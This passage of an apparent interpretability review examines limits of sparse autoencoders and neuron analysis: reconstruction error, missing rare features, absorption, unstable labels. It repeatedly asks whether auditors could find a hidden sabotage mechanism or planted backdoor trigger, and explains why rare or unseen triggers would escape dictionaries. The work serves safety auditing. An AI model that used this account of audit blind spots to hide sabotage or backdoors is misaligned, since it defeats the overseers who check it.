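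In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan showed that a dense component can also make the usual score almost meaningless. In many models, a few dimensions take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first in a text, and these values attract attention from other tokens. Because the values are so large, 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied lies along a single direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

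If a share w of the variance lies along the dominant direction, and the autoencoder rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, then

FVU outside the dominant direction ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

For example, when w is 0.999, an FVU of 0.0003 becomes 0.3. Delisle and Tan found a similar gap in Qwen-2.5-7B. Their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

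Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction, train the autoencoder on what is left, and then add the direction back. With 64 active latents in each case, this reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, to about 22% of the variance. In the other models, it reduced the error by only 0.8 to 4.9%.

The older results mostly hold despite this criticism. In the autoencoders that Engels and colleagues studied, the error outside the dominant direction was only 2 to 5% higher than the reported error. OpenAI's autoencoders also mostly lack this problem, because Gao and colleagues first rescaled every activation to the same length. But for Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's 2025 collection of autoencoders, the error outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the reported figure.

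Conjecture suggested that if different dictionaries agreed, this would show that the dictionaries had found the true features. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starting points, 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in another run. Removing the dominant direction largely fixed this for the most important latents, but across whole dictionaries only 44 to 68% of latents had a match.

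### Curved features

A model may also represent something as a curved surface in activation space. Language models seem to arrange some cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, in a circle. An autoencoder adds together straight directions, so it has to approximate a curved surface with many small flat pieces.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested whether curvature explains the floor. They fitted scaling laws to 844 published autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, whereas Gao and colleagues had fitted theirs at a single layer. The benefit of a wider dictionary varied greatly between layers. A wider dictionary helped little in the middle of the network and helped most about five-sixths of the way through, near the depth Gao and colleagues had chosen for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues' scaling law may therefore be too optimistic about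 other layers.

Curvature predicted this variation better than the other geometric properties that Zaher and colleagues measured. To separate the effects of curvature and the number of dimensions, they trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

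Their explanation depends on how many latents can be active at once. A surface with d dimensions can bend in up to d(d + 1)/2 additional directions, so following it closely may take d + d(d + 1)/2 active latents. They estimate that the activations at the six layers they studied most closely have about 15 to 26 dimensions. By this formula, following them closely would take 135 to 377 active latents, but autoencoders often use about 50.

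Curvature is a plausible reason for slow improvement, but a weaker argument for a permanent floor. A dictionary with a latent for every possible direction could rebuild any point, on a curved surface or elsewhere, with one active latent. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the error persists at unlimited width, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also concludes that curvature alone does not establish a floor. In real models, the evidence linking curvature to the floor comes from only six layers. The widest published autoencoders were also undertrained, which could make the floor look higher than it is.

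Curved features might cause another problem even if there is no permanent floor. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyse how an autoencoder divides its latents between features. If dividing a common curved surface into finer pieces reduces the average error more than learning a new feature does, a larger dictionary may use most of its extra latents on the surface. The FVU would keep falling, but the autoencoder would learn few new features.

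### Whether the floor has moved

The published figures do not show a clear decline:

| Source | Model and dictionary | Active latents per token | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, from the scaling law | GPT-4, 17 million latents | 64 | 26% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features | 235 | 22% of MLP outputs |
| Delisle and Tan | Open models, up to 33 thousand latents | 64 | 12–33% outside the dominant direction |

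These figures come from different models and measure different things, so their order means little. Comparisons within a single study are more informative, and most of the improvements they show are small. Better feature strengths reduced the total error by 3 to 5%, and removing the dominant direction helped by a similar amount or less in every model except Qwen-2.5-7B. Neither method came close to eliminating the remaining error at a fixed sparsity.

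Some newer dictionaries are designed for purposes other than leaving less unexplained. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described an autoencoder that works on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation, which gives auditors far fewer latents to read. An AI judge preferred its latents to ordinary ones as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The researchers call this measure "coverage", but it doesn't measure how much of the model's computation the latents explain. Averaging also hides brief events, because a mechanism active on one token of a 500-token turn appears in the average at 1/500 of its original strength.

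### Looking for danger in the remainder

The remainder can contain information that matters for safety, such as the signs of harmful intent that Smith and colleagues found missing from reconstructions. An auditor who already has an input that triggers sabotage could test whether the sabotage depends on the remainder by running the model on the reconstruction, checking whether the sabotage stops, and then adding the remainder back. If adding back only the linearly predictable part restores the sabotage, a linear probe might be able to detect the mechanism, because that part is a linear function of the activation.

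Without a triggering input, the auditor has little evidence except the remainder's size. An unusually large remainder could indicate that the model is processing something the dictionary doesn't cover, as with the scrambled malware request. But harmless oddities, such as an obscure language or a badly scanned document, would also produce large remainders.

A dangerous mechanism might not noticeably increase the remainder, the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Suppose the remainder normally accounts for 20% of an activation's squared length, and a sabotage mechanism adds a vector one-tenth as long as the activation, in a direction missing from the autoencoder's dictionary. If this vector is at right angles to the rest of the activation, it adds only 1% to the squared length, so the remainder rises from about 20% to 21%. Ordinary variation between tokens would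 easily hide the change.

Even eliminating the unexplained remainder on all available text would not rule out a rare dangerous mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could reach zero error on its training data and still have learned a different function from the model's.

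## Rare features and rare exceptions

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations closely and still have no latent for a rare feature. Researchers call such missing features "dark matter". Researchers label the latents it does have from inputs on which they have seen them active, and a label may be wrong on other inputs. Because of either problem, someone could read every label and still miss a sabotage mechanism.

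### Why training favours common features

Training minimises an average over tokens of the squared error plus a penalty on the strengths of the active latents. Suppose a feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens, and each time adds a vector of length s in a direction that no latent covers. Without a latent for this feature, the error is s² whenever it occurs. A latent that contributes strength a in the right direction changes this to

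(s − a)² + λa

which is smallest when a = s − λ/2. Adding the latent therefore lowers the training objective by

p × (s − λ/2)²

provided that s is larger than λ/2. The benefit is proportional to how often the feature occurs, and grows roughly with the square of its strength. TopK autoencoders have no penalty term, but their error is also an average over tokens, so frequency matters in the same way.

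If two features are equally strong, but one appears on one token in a thousand and the other on one in a billion, a latent for the common feature reduces total squared error a million times as much. The rare feature would have to be about a thousand times as strong to make up the difference. Even a second latent for the common feature is usually a better use of space. If it removed only 1% of the squared error on those tokens, it would still reduce the total 10,000 times as much as a latent for the rare feature.

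A wide enough dictionary would have room for both features, but the rare one would still be hard to learn. Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens. In that much text, a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens appears about 40 times, while the common feature appears 40 million times. Training adjusts a latent only on tokens where it is active, so an unused latent would first have to respond to the rare feature by chance and then learn its direction from about 40 examples.

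### How common a concept must be to get a latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how a concept's frequency affects its chance of getting a latent. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They called a latent "dead" if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the next and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents.

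This definition of "dead" would also cover latents for very rare features. A latent that perfectly detects a feature occurring once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million tokens. Most of the dead latents were probably unused, but the count doesn't distinguish them from latents for very rare features.

The researchers looked for a concept by giving the model a short prompt that named it and taking the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept. The model could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

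Templeton and colleagues repeated the test with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, while rare ones seldom did. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when it occurred slightly less often than once per N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. The same relationship held for all three dictionaries, so they expect that a concept seen once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

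That would be about 80 times as many as they had. If a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, the training data must grow by the same factor. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so it would rise nearly 7,000-fold. Even then, the concept would have only a 50% chance of getting its own latent, which isn't enough for an auditor who needs every concept to have one.

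The rule extrapolates from concepts that a single word can name, and the researchers estimated frequency by searching for that word, which overcounts elements such as lead, whose name has other meanings. A dictionary can also still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. But a person reading the list of latents would find no entry for the city, and would have to notice what the combination means.

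### Coffee shops and dark matter

In an Anthropic update from July 2024, Olah made a rough estimate of how many features were missing, based on what Claude knows about San Francisco. The largest dictionary had features for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops and can answer questions about street intersections. Olah assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests there are at least a hundred times as many features as the 13 million in the dictionary, or over a billion. Claude also knows who Olah is, but the researchers were far from extracting a feature for Olah.

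The estimate depends on whether each coffee shop has its own feature. The model might instead represent a shop through features for coffee, the neighbourhood and the words in its name, and it would then need far fewer features than there are shops. The example is therefore stronger evidence that the dictionary is incomplete than for any particular total number of features. Olah also suggested that models may have features for memorised passages of text, which could be extremely numerous and rare. He suggested that rare features might make up the vast majority of all features.

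Olah compared dictionaries to telescopes that show only the brightest stars, and said that features below some frequency may be impossible to extract without a method that is orders of magnitude more efficient. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) partly address this problem in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. They showed that ordinary training learns infrequent features slowly because latents that are active less often get smaller updates on average. Their method, BeFOND, rescales the updates so that rare and common features have the same local learning rate. It also replaces the encoder with a procedure that computes the feature strengths for each input step by step.

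On artificial data with known features, BeFOND detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, a BeFOND dictionary with 524,000 latents needed about 6 million tokens to match published autoencoders, trained on 8 billion tokens, at detecting labelled concepts. BeFOND's results kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the other methods largely stopped improving.

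A thousandfold saving in data is the kind of improvement Olah had in mind, but the test used concepts common enough for someone to have collected labelled examples. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens has only about a 0.6% chance of appearing in a sample of 6 million. A method that learns faster still needs the sample to contain at least one example.

### Dictionaries for a chosen subject

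Another way to get more examples of rare features is to choose the training text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) do this in *Decoding Dark Matter* to train what they call specialised sparse autoencoders. They start with a small set of examples about a subject, search a large corpus for similar passages, and train an existing general dictionary further on the results. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens from scientific papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related web text. The resulting dictionary represented a much larger share of rare physics terms than one trained further on the whole corpus.

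They also tested whether a specialised dictionary helps to correct a faulty classifier. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. To specialise the dictionaries, they started from five biographies and retrieved 8 million tokens. They then found latents that carried gender, removed their effect, and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

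| Classifier | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Corrected with general dictionaries | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Corrected with specialised dictionaries | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| General dictionaries, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Specialised dictionaries, then retrained | 93.4% | 89.5% |

The specialised dictionaries improved accuracy on the worst group by 12.5 percentage points. They had 908 latents active above a small threshold, compared with 602 in the general ones, so the researchers could probably control more precisely what they removed. Retraining the classifier after the correction reduced the advantage to half a point.

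Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective to give more weight to the tokens that a dictionary reconstructs worst. If L₁ to L_N are the losses on a batch of N examples, the new objective is

(1/t) × log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

For t close to zero, this is the ordinary average. For large t, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. The ordinary average is 1.009, so the high-loss example barely affects it. With t = 1 the objective is about 3.2, and with t = 10 it is about 9.3. On a small model trained on children's stories, this change reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error.

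This approach requires someone to know where to look. Muhamed and colleagues list dependence on the starting examples as a limitation. In the biography experiment, they knew that gender was the problem, and they used the balanced data that revealed it to choose which latents to remove. An auditor who trained a specialised dictionary on examples of insecure code might well find features that a general dictionary lacks. This would help find a sabotage mechanism only if the mechanism were active on some of those examples. The modified objective has the same limit, because it cannot emphasise the loss on a token that never appears in a batch.

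### A trigger that never appears in the data

If a mechanism's trigger never appears in the autoencoder's training text, p is zero in the formula above. Giving the mechanism a latent then has no benefit, however strong the mechanism is and however wide the dictionary. We therefore can't use the relationship that Templeton and colleagues found to estimate how large a dictionary would need to be, because no size would be enough.

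But the trigger may have appeared in the model's own training data, and auditors with access to that data could use it. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether frequency in the model's data or in the autoencoder's data mattered more, because the two were very similar. For a planted trigger, the difference could be decisive. Suppose an attacker plants 500 examples in 10 trillion tokens of general training text. The trigger then occurs once in 20 billion tokens, so a sample of 40 billion tokens would contain it about twice. By the rule of one live latent per token of rarity, the dictionary would need about 20 billion live latents.

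If the same 500 examples were in a fine-tuning set of 100 million tokens, the trigger would occur once in 200,000 tokens. A dictionary with a million latents, trained on that set, would probably learn it. Auditors should train a separate dictionary on each stage of the model's training data, because mixing a small fine-tuning set into general text would make the trigger rare again.

This doesn't help if no one planted the trigger. A model that forms a harmful plan only when it sees a real opportunity may never have encountered one in training. Similarly, in the billing fault described earlier, a dictionary could have latents for 29 February and for the unusual calendar format, both learned from ordinary text, but none for the combination that causes the fault.

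The same example shows that the frequency argument can be too pessimistic, because a dictionary can learn features from ordinary text for general abilities that a sabotage mechanism would probably reuse. Templeton and colleagues found features for security vulnerabilities, backdoors in code and deception. If the sabotage ran, some of these might be active, and someone monitoring them could become suspicious. Until then, their presence in the dictionary isn't evidence of sabotage, since harmless models have such features too. The dictionary would still lack a feature for the part of the mechanism that recognises the trigger.

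### Specificity and sensitivity

Even when a dictionary has a latent for a concept, the latent may not respond to every instance of it. Researchers measure a label's accuracy in two ways. Specificity is the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. Sensitivity is the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present. A latent labelled "sabotage" that is active on 100 of 1,000 cases of sabotage and on nothing else has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 10%. (Statisticians usually call the first of these measures precision, and use "specificity" for something else.)

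Specificity is easier to check because researchers can collect and read passages on which the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest activations all fit the labels well, but weaker ones were often on related things, such as other bridges.

A sample of this size can't exclude rare exceptions. Even if all 1,000 activations had fitted the label, by the rule of three up to 0.3% of activations could still be exceptions. If a latent is active on one token in a thousand, a service that processes a trillion tokens a day produces a billion activations, of which up to 3 million could be exceptions. Someone might have to find a handful of dangerous cases among them. Automatic scoring of whole dictionaries often uses 100 active examples per latent or fewer, so even if every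 example fits the label, it can't rule out exceptions on 3% of activations.

To measure a latent's sensitivity, researchers need to find examples of its concept without using the latent. In the July 2024 Anthropic update, Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude rate how relevant each of the four concepts was to 160,000 short passages. The passages contained about 20 million tokens, but too few were about the Golden Gate Bridge for a useful test of that latent. The other three latents were inactive on most passages about their concepts, even among those rated most relevant. For example, the latent for brain sciences was inactive on a passage about how scars inhibit nerve growth in the central nervous system.

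Other latents covered some of these gaps. One responded near the word "brain" in contexts where the original latent was often inactive, and another was active on every passage rated 9 or 10 for tourist attractions. A group of latents can therefore represent a concept better than any one of them, but even with groups, Turner and colleagues could not account for all the clear instances. They thought the brain sciences latent might represent something narrower than its label.

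A label can be too broad in a way that is hard to correct. In another Anthropic update, from August 2024, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly describe a "flower" latent that is active on a description of one flower and inactive on another. Either the latent doesn't match any simple concept, or the label needs to be more precise. In their test, Claude uses the label to predict which of two similar sentences activates the latent, so labels that miss such distinctions score worse. But someone has to write the sentences, and nobody would write one about a particular customer without a reason to suspect that customer's name.

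### Absorption

Some gaps in sensitivity result directly from how autoencoders are trained. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined latents in Gemma 2 2B that detect a word's first letter. One latent appeared to detect words starting with S but was inactive on "short". A second latent, for "short" itself, was active instead and also carried the information that the word starts with S. The researchers call this feature absorption.

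It happens because activating one latent incurs a smaller penalty than activating two. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each at length 1. An autoencoder with a latent for each would activate both on "short", for a total penalty of 2λ. Alternatively, the second latent could point halfway between the two directions. At strength √2, it would reconstruct the activation perfectly on its own, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The first latent would then have to be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain "starts with S" twice.

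Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent became inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

They also found that removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the language model's ability to name the word's first letter. Removing only the part of the latent that pointed towards "starts with S" eliminated this effect, so the model was using that part. Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent takes over. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders,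 has since added a measure of partial absorption.

Absorption is a serious problem for a safety argument that relies on finding every deception feature. A dictionary might have a latent for deception and another for software test results, and the second might absorb deception about test results. An auditor who checked that the deception latent never affects a model's reports would then miss the case that matters most. The reconstruction error wouldn't reveal the problem, since absorption doesn't increase it.

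A larger dictionary misses fewer features but tends to make absorption worse. A specific case can absorb a general feature only if it has its own latent, and a larger dictionary gives more of these cases their own latents. Chanin and colleagues found higher absorption in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Allowing more active latents made the first-letter latents more sensitive but less specific. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same trade-off in *SynthSAEBench*, using large artificial datasets where the true features were known, so poor labels and noisy measurements aren't its only causes.

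### Labels that change with the dataset

Researchers noticed that labels could be unreliable before they used sparse autoencoders on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. They collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in four datasets and looked for patterns. For neuron 221, the results were:

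| Dataset | What the most activating sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | The meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | An event on a particular date |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket or case |

A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a convincing but wrong label. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron examined. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of activating sentences but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets, so they weren't just seeing what they wanted to see. Random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

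The explanation is partly geometric. Sentences from each dataset occupied a separate region of activation space, and sentences with similar meanings were close together. Within one region, the sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common. In another region, the sentences farthest along the same direction are different and may have something else in common.

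Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) followed similar advice by using The Pile, a collection of many kinds of text, and by studying neurons that predict a particular next token, which should behave more consistently. It notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all come from one kind of text. Latents are usually easier to label than neurons, so the problem may be smaller for them. But a label based on The Pile is supported only in the regions of activation space that The Pile covers, and an attacker can choose a trigger outside those regions.

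### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Many dictionaries fail Conjecture's test of agreeing with one another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point. They paired each latent in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in another and counted the pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents each for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the figure was 42%.

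They then trained nine dictionaries on the small model. About 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Each dictionary had about 33,000 latents, so the nine together contained roughly 100,000 that appeared in only one dictionary. The rarest latents were the least likely to be shared. Many of the unmatched latents had good explanations, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary therefore seems to miss many features that another would find.

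Alternatively, the dictionaries may describe the same thing in different ways. Two people can each fully describe positions in a field using a pair of directions, even if their pairs have no direction in common. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group appeared in almost none. The individual latents in this smaller group differed between runs, but together they covered much the same part of activation space each time.

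These unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their explanations more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency.

This is good evidence that instability matters little for ordinary behaviour, but weaker evidence about rare dangers, because both measures of damage are averages over tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more reproducible dictionary by combining the latents from several runs and keeping those that recurred most often, and it explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. That seems a clear improvement for debugging, but the selection tends to discard rare latents, which are the ones an auditor would want to add. An auditor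 would do better to keep all the latents and accept many overlapping descriptions.

Other recent proposals include reserving groups of latents for features of different frequencies, and training dictionaries on text the model itself generates. Training on generated text might also help with hidden triggers, since some AuditBench models wrote messages that revealed their triggers. A dictionary trained on such messages could learn features that ordinary text would never activate.

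More stable dictionaries would still be incomplete. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which only one solution fits the data. One of them is that no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. The paper notes that researchers have little idea whether the dictionaries they train meet these conditions.

### Good scores on random networks

The usual measures of a dictionary's quality may not reveal any of these problems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting networks' activations. These networks had learned nothing, so their latents couldn't correspond to learned features. Another language model wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to judge where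 the latent was active. In many settings, the explanations for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

A likely reason is that a random network still gives a word a consistent representation. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's initial representation in the trained network with fresh noise every time the word occurred, scores fell to near chance. Latents in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and such latents are easy to explain accurately. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. This agrees with the earlier experiment by Marks and collaborators.

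So an accurate explanation of when a latent is active can get a high score without revealing anything the model has learned to compute. This doesn't mean that the latents of trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between the scores of random and trained networks in the smallest models, and earlier work found a gap in single-layer models. In larger models, where safety matters more, the scores of random and trained networks were harder to tell apart.

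*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with ones whose encoder or decoder starts out random and stays fixed, or nearly fixed, during training. Ordinary autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at detecting concepts with a single latent in only 21, and at changing the model's behaviour in a targeted way in only 20. With three runs of each kind, these tests could easily miss real differences, but a method that finds a model's true features should beat random directions by a wide margin.

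Researchers have begun to build such comparisons into their measurements. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which studies image models, found that even untrained autoencoders match more human concepts as they get larger, because there are more latents to choose from. The paper therefore subtracts the untrained score from the trained one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses artificial data to add a comparison at the other extreme, a perfect dictionary made from the true features. The data has 16,384 features and the dictionary has 4,096 entries, so even the perfect dictionary omits three-quarters of the features.

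## Using neurons or weights as the complete list of parts

A sparse autoencoder can miss a rare feature because it learns its latents from examples. But anyone with access to a model can list all of its neurons and weights, and that list includes every part of a sabotage mechanism, even one that has never run. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that neurons are also much easier to understand than the field had believed. If they are right, auditors could stop worrying about missing parts, but they would still need to know whether each part's label holds on every input.

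### An exact list that researchers had given up on

Suppose an MLP layer has n neurons. On a given token, neuron i has an activation aᵢ and adds that multiple of its fixed pattern wᵢ to the residual stream. In most recent models, the layer as a whole adds exactly

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

There is no remainder on any input. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so its list has about 459,000 entries.

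A neuron in such a model computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron adds either its pattern or the opposite pattern. Researchers call these two signs the neuron's poles and often label them separately.

A list of MLP neurons leaves out the attention layers, which typically hold between a fifth and a third of the weights in each pair of attention and MLP layers. A list of weights would cover attention too, but it would have billions of entries, and a single weight means very little by itself.

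Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because they seemed impossible to label. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Its researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

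Interest in neurons has since revived. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community. Even if every explanation described a different neuron, about 85% would have no explanation.

### Two hundred neurons that choose a verb

Some of the earlier evidence against neurons came from unfairly comparing autoencoder latents with the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output, where the patterns of all the neurons are already mixed together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the neuron activations aᵢ instead, and this alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

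Researchers studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs in four types of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each type, they used 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb, and built a circuit from the neurons with the highest estimates.

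To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages. If m is the margin by which the model prefers the correct verb, then

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron has its average activation. For example, if the margin is 5 in the full model, 0 with no neurons and 4.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.96. They also did the reverse, averaging the neurons in the circuit and keeping the rest, to check that the model could no longer do the task.

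A circuit of about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both tests. It was about as small and accurate as the best circuits made of autoencoder latents, some of which could also include what the autoencoder left unexplained. Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons.

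These results support existence claims but are weak evidence about rare mechanisms, partly because each test used only 40 new pairs of sentences. Even if a circuit matched the model on all 40, it could fail on up to about 7% of similar sentences. A sabotage neuron that never activated on these sentences would also have an average activation close to zero. Replacing its activation with the average would change nothing, so a circuit without the neuron could still get a perfect score.

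The figure of 200 is also small because the task is narrow. If the averages come from sentences of the same type, they keep what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit then only has to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

### The cat-and-car neuron, reinterpreted

The standard example of polysemanticity was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info explained that, as far as anyone could tell, the neuron was not responding to anything that cats and cars share. Cammarata, who helped discover the neuron, has since concluded that it responds to a V shape common to both, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review.

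Cammarata has also changed his mind about a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers had thought the network was storing the car feature in them so that later neurons could recover it. On re-examination, no later neuron read that combination of neurons, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The last layer of InceptionV1 has almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with the same size and training data, but changed the architecture to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories instead of combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car.

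For language models, Cammarata's estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles, so between 65,000 and 130,000 poles would not yet be understood. That share may be small enough for debugging, but those poles could easily include a sabotage mechanism.

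Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation the auditor includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These are clearly related, but the label "*Titanic*" alone leaves them out.

Cammarata attributes most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses during training that build on its earlier ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense in hindsight, but an auditor who had seen only the first could not have predicted the last. To rule out a dangerous use of a neuron, an auditor would need to know all of its uses.

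A neuron can also have a single job that people don't recognise. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of someone who has never heard of entropy studying a component that is more active when a system is warmer and when two gases mix. They would conclude that the component had two unrelated jobs. The post argues that polysemanticity and superposition are separate ideas. A network might have neurons that each do one clear thing and still represent other features through combinations of neurons. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much such combinations matter.

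### Dropping 92% of activations

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that picks a few experts for each token. The researchers kept only the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

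This result makes it easier to explain what the model does on a particular token, because the explanation can ignore most of the neurons. The full list of neurons is still just as long, because different neurons are strongly active on different tokens. A strongly active sabotage neuron would be included in the explanation, unlike a rare feature that an autoencoder had never learned, but sabotage that relied on many weak activations would be left out.

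A 2.9% rise in loss is also compatible with serious failures. If the loss is normally 2, it rises by 0.058 on average. That increase could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from about 10 extra units of loss on one token in 170 and no change on the rest. Similarly, Bushnaq argued in 2024 that an autoencoder's reconstruction might capture only 10% or 50% of a model's features and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

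The result came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each, the study measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the four families without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

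| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
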